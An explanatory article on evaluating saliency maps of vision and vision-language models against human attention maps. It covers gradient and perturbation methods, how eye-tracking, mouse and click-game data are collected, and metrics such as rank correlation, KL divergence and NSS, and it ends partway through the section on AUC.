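# Human attention maps as ground truth for evaluating saliency in vision models

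## Saliency maps, human attention maps and why they are compared

A saliency map gives every pixel or patch of an image a score, meant to show how much a vision model relied on it to produce its output. It usually appears as a heat map laid over the image. A human attention map has the same form but marks the regions that people looked at, clicked on or sharpened, either from one person or averaged over several. Researchers often evaluate saliency maps by comparing them with human attention maps, which they treat as the correct answer.

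Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give an example from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. The image shows a man with a banana, and the question is "What is the man eating?" To make the human map, people received blurred pictures and sharpened the parts that mattered for the answer, in this case the banana. Wu and Mooney found that the banana was also the region that most influenced a standard VQA model's answer, but the model answered "hot dog", which was a much more frequent answer in its training data.

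Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe the opposite case, also with bananas, in *Taking a HINT*. A model answers "What color are the bananas?" with "yellow" however ripe they are, while its saliency map highlights the produce stand. The example illustrates their wider finding that vision-and-language models often rely on image regions far from where people look. Here the mismatch with human attention exposes a fault in the model, whereas the match in the hot-dog example hides one. Interpreting either result correctly requires some knowledge of what the models compute and how the maps are produced.

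### What the models put out

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category it was trained to recognize. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps for a network that was trained on 1.2 million labelled images and outputs 1,000 class scores. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the prediction.

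The VQA models of the 2010s are also classifiers. One network encodes the image and another encodes the question, then the model merges the two encodings and scores a fixed list of answers, typically about 1,000 (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*). The hot-dog model first detects objects in the image and keeps one list of features for each of the top 36, so a saliency map for this kind of model scores boxes around objects instead of single pixels.

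A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) studies Qwen3-VL-8B, in which an image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of image tokens and a 36-layer language model processes these together with the prompt. To write an answer, a VLM scores every possible next word or piece of a word, adds one to the text, and repeats. A saliency map for a classifier explains the score of one answer from a fixed list, but a VLM's answer depends on a long series of scores, so the researcher has to pick a word to explain or average over all the words.

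### How a map comes out of a model

Many VQA models, and VLMs generally, use a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model computes a weight for every image patch and adds up the patches' features in proportion to these attention weights. The weights can be read off directly as a map. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained four captioning models that divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. For each caption, they averaged each patch's weight over all the words, put the averages back on the grid and enlarged it to 256 by 256 pixels.

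Choosing the weights is harder in a transformer because it runs many attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Two of the four captioning models had 32 heads each. Christian and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the head that best matched their participants' eye movements, and reported the result for that head. This is a sensible way to test whether any part of the model resembles human gaze, but it reports the model's best case and does not show how much the caption depended on that head.

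The evidence on whether attention weights affect a model's output is mixed. Gandikota and Bau scored all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much their attention shifted to the panel of a six-panel comic strip that the prompt asked about. They then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads to attend to a panel of their choosing. The model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance, while forcing random heads did not redirect the answer. The high-scoring heads can evidently control what the model describes, but this experiment does not show how much they influence its answers when they are not forced.

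In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju and colleagues found a much looser link between attention weights and the answer in an older VQA model. They masked image regions one at a time, recorded the change in the answer's score, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation (agreement between two orderings, from -1 to 1) was only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for gradient-based importance scores, the next kind of map. They attribute the low correlation for attention weights to the layers after the attention step, which do not have to use its output. Attention weights may therefore serve as a saliency map in one model, or in some of its heads, but not in another.

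**Gradients.** Simonyan and colleagues began from a simple case. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how important its pixel was. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map is then

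$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

where $I$ is the image, $S_c$ the score for class $c$, $i$ and $j$ the row and column of a pixel, and $k$ its colour channel (red, green or blue). One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. A high value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a good deal. This is a statement about small changes only, and it need not predict what happens to the score when an entire object disappears.

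Raw gradient maps are also noisy. Class-activation maps such as Grad-CAM are clearer but less detailed. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For each grid, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients into one weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative totals to zero, since those cells probably support other classes. For VGG, a common network, the result is a 14-by-14 heat map. The older method, class activation mapping, worked only for networks with one particular architecture, and others had to be altered and retrained first.

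The calculation starts from one chosen score, so the same image gives a different map for each possible answer. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The Grad-CAM map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

**Perturbation.** The third approach changes the image and watches the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Written as a drop in score, the value for a patch $p$ is

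$$M_p = S_c(I) - S_c(I_{\setminus p})$$

where $I_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered and $S_c$ may be either the raw score or the probability. In one of their photographs, of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

A later method, RISE, uses many random masks. It multiplies the image by each mask, runs the model, weights the mask by the resulting class score, and averages all the weighted masks, as Sakowicz (2022) describes in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*. Perturbation needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on almost any classifier. It is slow, however, because every mask requires a full run of the model, and Sakowicz found that masks with very small cells give noisy maps unless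 there are more than 10,000 of them.

The main weakness of occlusion is that the covering, such as a grey square, adds content the network may never have seen in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that when the score falls, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the hidden feature or reacted to the altered image.

Because the methods measure different things, they produce different maps of the same model. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with occlusion maps (the grey-square kind) over 2,510 images. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, and guided backpropagation, a refined pixel-gradient method, reached 0.168. The best of the five methods scored 0.261. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM was the more accurate method, which is fair as a ranking, but all five agreed only loosely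 with the occlusion maps.

### Two senses of "saliency"

Psychologists used "salient" to describe things that draw the eye before the word was applied to explanations of neural networks. Attention depends partly on the picture itself, through contrast, colour or an odd shape, which psychologists call bottom-up attention, and partly on the viewer's goals and expectations, which they call top-down attention.

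Computer models of human gaze grew out of this work. The Itti-Koch model, which Christian and colleagues used as a baseline, marks places whose brightness, colour or orientation contrasts with their surroundings. Another model, by Judd and colleagues, learned from the eye movements of people who looked freely at images for three seconds. The output of such a model is often called a saliency map too, but "fixation prediction" is a less confusing name because the model predicts human fixations, the points where the eye rests briefly. These predictions are made without a classifier, so they cannot explain a classifier's decisions.

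The two senses of saliency are close when the model predicting human gaze is itself a VLM. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked VLMs where they would look in an image, either to search for a target or under a free-viewing instruction. Ten people viewed the same images in each condition. The free-viewing answers of one model, Qwen, had an average correlation of 0.48 with the gaze of people who viewed freely and 0.35 with the gaze of people who searched. These correlations measure how well Qwen predicts human gaze under each instruction. They don't show which patches Qwen used to produce its answers, which would have to be investigated with one of the methods above.

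The experiment also illustrates that human attention maps depend on the task. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) shows one picture of a person with a racket, paired with two questions. People sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and racket when asked "Which game is being played?" A human map made for one task may therefore be a poor standard for a model doing another.

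### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing them is dangerous. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how well it matches what people find convincing or would mark themselves.

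Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight the snow, which would strike most viewers as wrong. A map that highlighted the animal's face would look right to them but misrepresent the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for vision-language tasks, quotes a definition of a faithful explanation as one that describes how the model decided, which can be quite different from a sound argument for the right answer.

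A saliency map that looks odd to people can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on further images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a broader test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. This improvement is good reason to think the maps had accurately shown the network relying on the wrong features.

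Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The VQA experiments in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) suggest that people could easily be misled this way. Users expected a model to answer correctly when its map pointed to the relevant part of the image, so they would presumably have trusted the hot-dog model.

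### Why researchers turned to human maps, and the two questions

Nobody has a direct record of which parts of an image a model used. When developers release a model, anyone can inspect every number inside it, but none of those numbers is the importance of an image patch. Wang and colleagues describe this as a problem with too many unknowns. A method has to divide a single prediction among thousands of inputs, and infinitely many divisions are possible without further conditions. "Importance" has no agreed mathematical definition that would supply those conditions.

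Human attention maps are a convenient substitute for ground truth in evaluating saliency maps. People can produce them in quantity (Das and colleagues collected maps for 58,475 question-image pairs from the VQA training set), and they do not depend on the saliency methods under test. Researchers can also use them to study how closely machine vision resembles ours. A single score comparing human and saliency maps for the same images can therefore end up being used to judge both whether the saliency method explains the model correctly and how closely the model's vision resembles ours, which are separate questions.

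One reason to compare saliency maps with human attention maps is to find out whether a model relies on the regions that people look at. Christian and colleagues had a similar aim when they varied the parts of their captioning models to see which brought the models' attention closer to human gaze. Learning what a model relies on requires a saliency map that is already known to be faithful.

The other question is whether the saliency map is a faithful account of the model. The test is to intervene, for instance by hiding the regions the map marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle this question, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

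It is disputed whether agreement with people can count as indirect evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model. But a single agreement score cannot establish both whether the map is faithful and whether the model relies on the same regions as people. If a saliency map and a human map disagree, the model may have relied on regions that people ignore, or it may have relied on the same regions as people and the map is wrong. Das and colleagues found that the attention weights of VQA models matched human maps poorly, and concluded that the models did not seem to be "looking" at the same regions as people. The 0.10 correlation in *Taking a HINT* comes from a different VQA model, so it does not refute them, but it leaves open the possibility that the attention weights did not show which regions their models used.

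High agreement is also hard to interpret. Das and colleagues scored the Judd fixation model, which receives neither the question nor any information about the VQA models. Its maps matched the human maps better than the attention weights of any VQA model they tested did, largely because both the Judd maps and the human maps favour the middle of the image.

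## How human attention maps are collected

Das and colleagues compared VQA models with human maps made by people who used a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture. Researchers also collect human attention maps by recording eye movements, tracking mouse movements, running clicking games and asking people to draw boxes or outlines. These methods record different kinds of behaviour, so a saliency map can agree well with the map from one method and poorly with the map from another.

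### From eye movements to a heatmap

Many times a second, an eye tracker measures which point on a screen a person is looking at. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) recorded people answering questions about images at 2,000 samples a second, so three seconds of looking yields 6,000 positions for each eye. Researchers turn these positions into a heatmap in four steps.

The first step is to find the fixations, when the eye rests between jumps. Software groups the samples from each fixation into one point with a position and a duration. This reduces the 6,000 samples to a handful of points. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) counted about ten fixations per person in three seconds. It separated fixations from jumps with a cluster-analysis program called Cluster Fix, while Sood and colleagues used the tracker's own software with its default settings.

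Next, researchers may weight each fixation by its duration, as Christian and colleagues did, so that a long look counts for more than a glance. They then replace each fixation with a smooth hill, a Gaussian, and add up the hills:

$$H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a position in the image, $x_i$ is the position of fixation $i$, $d_i$ is its duration (or 1 if every fixation counts equally), and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. Both *AiR* and *VQA-MHUG* used a $\sigma$ of about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The blur accounts for people seeing a small area sharply rather than a single point, and for eye-tracker error, which averaged 0.62 degrees in *VQA-MHUG*.

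The last step is to combine data from several viewers. Sood and colleagues averaged the maps of three viewers, and Chen and colleagues pooled the fixations of all their participants. Combining matters because one person's map predicts another's poorly. When Christian and colleagues recorded 49 students looking at 200 photographs, the average correlation between two people doing the same task on the same image was only 0.272 for one task and 0.248 for the other. A group average is much steadier because individual viewers' habits largely cancel out.

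### Looking freely and looking for something

The simplest instruction to give viewers is to look at the picture. The Judd model was trained on gaze recorded this way, so its training data does not depend on the question a model has to answer.

Christian and colleagues measured how much the task changes where people look. One group of students described the whole scene, and the other picked a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. For each image, the researchers averaged the maps within each group, and the mean correlation between the two averages across images was 0.658. The groups evidently looked at many of the same places. Finding how much of the remaining difference came from the task would require comparing this figure with the correlation between two groups doing the same task.

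Chen and colleagues recorded the gaze of twenty participants as they worked out answers to questions about images, using a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. In each trial, participants read the question for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to see the image for three seconds. The question then reappeared and they answered it. The 1,422 questions came from GQA, a large collection that a program generated from structured descriptions of photographs. To get questions that required a search, Chen and colleagues kept only images in which the objects relevant to the question covered at most 4% of the area. One of them then removed ambiguous questions by hand.

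People answered 77.6% of the questions correctly on average, and 934 questions received both right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used this to make separate maps for people who answered correctly and people who did not. The two groups made almost the same number of fixations and favoured the middle of the picture to the same degree, but they looked at different things. When the task was to identify an attribute of an object, attention on the relevant object was 4.17 standard deviations above the map's average for people who were right, and 2.03 for people who were wrong. A human map made without separating people by their answers therefore includes fixations from some who were looking in the wrong place.

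For *VQA-MHUG*, 49 participants read a question and then saw the image while an eye tracker recorded their gaze on both. They had no time limit, but Sood and colleagues told them to move on once they had understood the question, answered it or decided to skip it. The dataset covers 3,990 question-image pairs, each with recordings from three people. Sood and colleagues chose questions that people find easy and that two VQA models often got wrong.

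Viewing time affects what the maps record. *AiR* gave participants three seconds, so someone who found the answer after one second had two more to look around, and someone who needed five could not finish. In *VQA-MHUG* participants decided when to stop, so the maps should include less looking after the answer was found, although they still include every irrelevant region participants looked at while searching for it.

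Sood and colleagues also tested whether their maps covered enough of the image to answer the questions. They hid the parts of 300 images that the maps marked as unattended and showed the masked images to two new people, who answered 62.43% of the questions correctly. People who had seen the full images scored 63.87%. Two people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the regions around the fixations usually contained the information needed to answer.

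### Following a mouse instead of an eye

Eye tracking requires equipment and a participant in the room, so it is expensive to collect for thousands of images. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) replaced the tracker with a computer mouse. Online workers saw a blurred image and moved the cursor wherever they wanted to look, and the area around the cursor became sharp. The blur imitates human vision, which is detailed only near the point of gaze, and the cursor's path stands in for the eye's. The maps cover at least 10,000 images. Workers had no question to answer, so the maps are a substitute for free-viewing gaze.

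Sood and colleagues compared their gaze maps with several other collections on the images they had in common. Their collection shared no images with *AiR*, so they showed their participants 195 extra *AiR* items. They also correlated each collection with an artificial map that has a single spot in the center.

| Collection | Method | Rank correlation with *VQA-MHUG* gaze | Rank correlation with a central spot |
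|---|---|---|---|
| *VQA-MHUG* (between participants) | gaze, with a question | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| *AiR* | gaze, with a question | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| *SALICON* | mouse, no question | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT (Das and colleagues) | sharpening, with a question | 0.612 | 0.339 |

Sood and colleagues conclude that mouse data are a weaker stand-in for gaze. The figures are consistent with that, but the mouse collections differ from *VQA-MHUG* in more than the instrument. *SALICON* workers had no question, and VQA-HAT workers usually knew the answer before they began. It is odd, on the face of it, that people with no question came slightly closer to question-driven gaze than people with one. The central spot probably explains part of this. *SALICON* and *VQA-MHUG* lean towards the middle by about the same amount, which raises their correlation, as it did for the Judd maps. (Sood and colleagues write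 that gaze is more centre-biased than both mouse collections, but their own numbers support this only for VQA-HAT.)

### Sharpening a picture to answer a question

Das and colleagues built VQA-HAT using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a low-resolution picture that gave a rough idea of the scene, and rubbed the mouse over the parts that mattered for a question. Each stroke over a spot made it sharper. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task.

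In the no-answer version, workers saw the blurred picture and the question, and typed an answer when they were ready. Many began by lightly sharpening large areas to get their bearings, but they could not tell when to stop. Das and colleagues give the example of a picture with three players and the question "How many players are visible in the image?" A worker might sharpen a patch with two players in it and type "2", so the third player never appears in the map. Questions that began "Is there" had the same problem. A worker asked about the colour of a bus can stop after finding the bus, but a count is correct only if nothing has been missed, which the worker cannot check in a blurred picture.

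The answer-shown version added the correct answer, and workers were now asked to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question from the result. A worker who knew that the answer was 3 kept sharpening until they found the third player. The full-image version also showed the original sharp image. Although these workers in principle had everything they needed to make the best maps, they found it hard to imagine what someone who had never seen the original would need.

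To compare the versions, Das and colleagues showed the sharpened pictures to a new set of people and asked them the questions. Their accuracy was 75.2% with pictures from the no-answer version, 78.7% with the answer-shown version, and 71.2% with the full-image version. People who saw the original pictures scored 80.0%. Das and colleagues judged the answer-shown version to be the best.

An accuracy of 78.7% is close to the ceiling, but some of it may not come from the sharpened regions. People can answer some questions from the blur alone and others by guessing, much as the VQA model guessed "hot dog". The comparison has no condition in which people answered from the blurred picture with nothing sharpened. The check would also miss maps that mark too much, because a fully sharpened picture is the original. Das and colleagues relied on pay to prevent this. Workers earned more by finishing quickly,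 so they had a reason to sharpen little.

VQA-HAT has attention maps for 58,475 training pairs, a little under a quarter of the VQA training set, and for 1,374 of the 121,512 validation pairs. About 800 workers made the maps. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation pair, and the average rank correlation between workers was 0.623. Chen and colleagues object that marking a blurred picture after the fact may not show where people attend while they do the task. This objection is strongest for the answer-shown version, because its workers already had the answer and were preparing the picture for somebody else.

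### Clicking in a game

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) describe Clicktionary, an online game for two players, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* The teacher sees a photograph of an object, and the student sees a blank square and has to name the object. As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, patches of it measuring 18 by 18 pixels appear in the same places on the student's square. The fewer patches the student needs, the better the pair scores.

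Linsley and colleagues designed the rules to prevent shortcuts. Once the teacher starts, patches keep appearing until the student recognises the object, so the teacher must choose the starting point carefully. Each patch must lie close to the one before, which stops teachers from scattering dots across the picture or drawing the outline of an object as a hint. The student's square starts blank because a blurred version would show the general look of the scene. Nobody could then tell whether the student had used the revealed patches or the blur, which is a problem with VQA-HAT.

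The importance map for an image is the average number of patches at each pixel over all the pairs who played it. Two rounds of the game covered 200 photographs from ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues split the players randomly into two halves and compared the halves' average maps. The rank correlation was 0.88 in the first round, which had 46 players, and 0.79 in the second, which had 14. However, pairs who needed few patches produced more concentrated maps than pairs who needed many.

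The game was hard to scale because it needed two players at the same time. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with the object's name above it and paints over the most informative parts, while the network classifies the object from those parts alone. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster recognition earns more points, and the top scorers won gift cards. Between February and September 2017, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images.

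ClickMe has only about 2.4 maps per image, whereas 23 pairs played each image in the first round of Clicktionary. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) use both collections in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* and call Clicktionary the more reliable. They report an agreement of 0.66 between random halves of the ClickMe players.

The network raises a more serious worry than the small number of maps. If players learned what the network responded to, ClickMe maps would partly describe that network, and researchers who later used them to judge other networks would be comparing machines with a machine. The partner was VGG16, a version of the VGG network, so similar classifiers might score too well. Linsley and colleagues offer several reasons to think this did not happen:

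- Players completed 380 rounds on average, fewer than the 1,000 object categories in the game, so they had little chance to learn the network's habits category by category.
- They did not know how the painted areas appeared to the network.
- The 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds (53.61%) than in the first (53.64%).
- On ten images that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a rank correlation of 0.59, about as high as the 0.55 between the two rounds of Clicktionary.

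The flat success rate is the best evidence, although players might have learned a general habit, such as starting with a face, in their first few rounds. The comparison with Clicktionary supports the same conclusion but is based on only ten pictures.

None of this rules out two effects that need no learning by the players. One is that the network decided when a round ended. A picture that VGG16 recognised at once produced a small map, and a picture that it found difficult produced seven seconds of painting, so the extent of a map reflects the network's difficulties as well as the player's choices. Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from every round, including roughly half in which the network never recognised the object. (They give 47% in one place as the share of rounds that timed out and in another as the share that succeeded.)

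The category names can also affect which parts of an image people mark. A Clicktionary student could answer "dog" for a border collie, but ClickMe's network had to choose among 1,000 categories that include many separate breeds. A player trying to convey "border collie" has reason to paint the markings on the coat, while a face or an ear may be enough for "dog". The two sets of maps may therefore reflect slightly different recognition tasks for the same photograph.

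Linsley and colleagues tested whether ClickMe maps were useful to people. They flashed partly masked pictures at 120 online participants, who had 550 milliseconds to see each one and say whether it showed an animal. Participants who saw the regions ClickMe players had marked reached their best accuracy when only 6% of the image's pixels were visible. Participants who saw the regions SALICON marked did not reach it until the whole picture was visible. The regions marked in ClickMe help people recognise objects quickly, at least when the choice is as broad as animal or not.

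### Drawing boxes and outlines

The oldest kind of human marking in computer vision is the box or outline around an object. It records where the object is and gives every pixel inside equal weight. In ClickMe, by contrast, players marked mostly the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. An outline is easy to check, because two annotators can hardly disagree about whether a pixel belongs to the object. Researchers often use boxes as targets for saliency maps without making any claim about attention.

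Boxes can also represent steps of reasoning. Chen and colleagues broke each question into basic operations and used GQA's annotations to list the objects needed at each one. In one example, the viewer has to find a pair of jeans, then the girl wearing them, then the bag to her left. The boxes show the order in which a viewer should look at the objects, given the structure of the question, but eye tracking is needed to find out whether people follow it.

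### Counting, and "Is there a dog?"

The three players in the Das example are easy to mark with boxes, one each and all of equal weight. Gaze is less predictable, because people can take in three players at a glance and may look at the grass between them. With twelve players, they would probably have to look at one after another. Maps from the answer-shown version of VQA-HAT should cover all three players if the worker follows the instruction.

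Questions about objects missing from the image are harder for every method. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the picture shows a street without one, a viewer in an eye-tracking study will look wherever a dog might be, perhaps along the pavement and in the doorways. The heatmap will record those places although they contain nothing relevant. The three-second limit in *AiR* could cut such a search short.

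Das and colleagues report that showing workers the answer fixed the problem with "Is there" questions, because workers kept sharpening until they found the region that held the answer. This works when the answer is "yes", but when it is "no", no small region can show that the object is absent from the rest of the picture. A conscientious worker would have to sharpen the whole picture, and a worker paid by the task would presumably sharpen a few spots and move on. Outlining the object doesn't work either, because there is nothing to outline. The clicking games avoid the problem because every picture in them contains the object to be named, but this also means their maps don't cover questions where the object is absent.

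Questions about whether something exists are too common to ignore. Wang, Qi and Chen (2025) collected 718 questions with gaze data from a wearable eye tracker for *GazeVLM*, and 109 of them are of this kind, such as whether a computer mouse is visible on the desk. That example limits the search to the desk. When a question sets no such limit, the human map records how someone searched, and the map of a model that correctly answers "no" need not resemble it.

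### Search, reasoning and what others need

How a recording starts and stops has a lot to do with what it contains:

| Collection | What the person knew beforehand | What ended the recording |
|---|---|---|
| *AiR* | the question | a three-second limit |
| *VQA-MHUG* | the question | the viewer's own decision |
| VQA-HAT, answer shown | the question and the correct answer | the worker's own decision |
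| Clicktionary | what the full photograph showed | a human partner naming the object, or a skip |
| ClickMe | the full photograph and the object's name | the network recognising the object, or a seven-second limit |

Gaze during a task reflects both search and reasoning. Chen and colleagues partly separated the two by dividing each three-second recording into one-second slices. In the first second, people explored, and little of their attention fell on the relevant objects. In the second, they concentrated on the objects needed for the early steps of the question. In the third, people who went on to answer correctly moved to the objects needed for the later steps, while the attention of those who answered wrongly shifted away from the relevant objects. These slices are the closest any of these collections comes to a record of reasoning, but an ordinary heatmap adds them together and loses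 the order of fixations on which that record depends.

VQA-HAT's no-answer version also recorded a search, though a slower and more deliberate one. When workers knew the answer, their maps instead recorded their judgement of what another person would need to see. The clicking games collect the same kind of judgement. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes ClickMe players as teaching virtual students, and the maps as showing the features that people thought were important. People may be wrong about which features they themselves use. The flashed-picture experiment shows that the marked parts are enough for other people to recognise an animal, but it does not show whether the players relied on those parts.

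Deliberate marking and looking can give very different maps of the same picture. When Linsley and colleagues ran a third round of Clicktionary on photographs from *SALICON*, the importance maps had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the mouse-tracked ones, although Clicktionary players agreed closely with each other (0.85). Part of the gap is due to the task, since *SALICON* workers explored whole scenes while Clicktionary players focused on one object. But a player who marks only an elephant's trunk has probably also looked at the rest of the elephant and at whatever is next to it. Marking is meant to record which parts of an image mattered to a person, as a saliency map is meant to do for a model, but it relies on people's opinions of what mattered. Gaze data avoids this problem but includes many looks that contributed nothing.

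## How agreement between two maps is measured

A human attention map, whether it comes from an eye tracker, a mouse or a clicking game, is a grid of numbers, and so is a saliency map. Researchers compare them using a formula that turns two grids into one score. They mostly borrow these formulas from research on predicting gaze. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), for example, uses such formulas to compare two kinds of explanation for image classifiers. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of these formulas and found that some rank the same gaze-prediction models quite differently.

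A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose an image has six patches, and the scores in each map add up to 1:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Model map | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Patches 2 to 6 rank in the same order in both maps, but patch 1 has the highest score in the human map and the lowest in the model map.

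### Correlation

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the patches. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of patch $i$ in the two maps, $n$ is the number of patches and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The human ranks run from 1 to 6, and the model's are 6, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranks differ by 5 for the first patch and by 1 for each of the others, so the squared differences add up to 30 and $\rho = 1 - 180/210 = 0.14$.

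Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. With $h_i$ and $m_i$ for the human and model scores, and bars for their averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The average patch value is 1/6 in both maps. Patch 1 is 0.233 above average in the human map and 0.117 below average in the model map, so it contributes -0.027 to the numerator of $r$. The other five patches together contribute +0.024, which brings the numerator to -0.003. The denominator is 0.068, and $r$ is -0.05.

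Two standard measures therefore differ in sign on the same pair of maps. Both values are close to zero, so neither means much for a single image. But published scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of images, and the choice of correlation will shift the average if the mismatches tend to be of this kind.

Das and colleagues chose rank correlation because changing a model's temperature setting can make its attention map more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order of the patches. For example, squaring the six model scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the map more peaked, with values of roughly 0.01, 0.42, 0.29, 0.19, 0.07 and 0.03. Spearman's correlation stays at 0.14, while Pearson's rises from -0.05 to 0.09.

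Spearman's correlation gives the same score to a map that singles out one patch and a map that is almost flat if both rank the patches in the same order. In the captioning study by Christian and colleagues, the models with the best rank correlations spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, while the human maps were concentrated on about 18 to 26. Rank correlation also gives the order of the unimportant patches as much weight as the order of the important ones. Many patches in a sharpening map have the same score, so Das and colleagues added tiny random numbers to break the ties and averaged the results of three runs.

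### Maps as probabilities

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats each map as a probability distribution and measures how badly the model's distribution stands in for the human one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,M) = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

Zero means the maps are identical, and there is no upper limit. In the example the divergence is 0.57. Patch 1 alone contributes 0.83, because the human score there is eight times the model's, and the other patches bring the total down. A flat map, with 1/6 everywhere, would get 0.27. By this measure a map with no information about the image is better than the model's map, because it never puts a very low score where people looked.

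KL divergence is very sensitive to such gaps. Bylinskii and colleagues took human maps, set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero, and compared the result with the originals. Pearson's correlation was still 0.85, but the KL divergence was 2.55, worse than the 2.09 they found for a flat map. Where the model's score is exactly zero, the formula would give infinity, so researchers add a small constant, and its size affects the result. KL divergence also depends on the order of the maps, and swapping the two in the example changes it from 0.57 to 0.36.

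### Measures based on fixations

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) needs the fixations themselves. It rescales the model map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled scores at the $N$ fixations:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{m_{x_k}-\bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $x_k$ is the patch that contains fixation $k$ and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores. An NSS of 1 means that the model's scores at the fixated patches are, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. In the example, if 100 fixations follow the human map exactly, with 40 on patch 1, 25 on patch 2 and so on, NSS is -0.04. Pearson's correlation has the same sign, which is expected because NSS is approximately a version of Pearson's correlation for individual fixations, as Bylinskii and colleagues show.

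The area under the ROC curve (AUC) comes from signal detection. The researcher sets a threshold on the model map and records two numbers: the share of fixated patches above the threshold, and the share of unfixated patches above it. Repeating this for every threshold traces a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fixated patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfixated one:

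$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(m_{\text{fixated}} > m_{\text{unfixated}})$$

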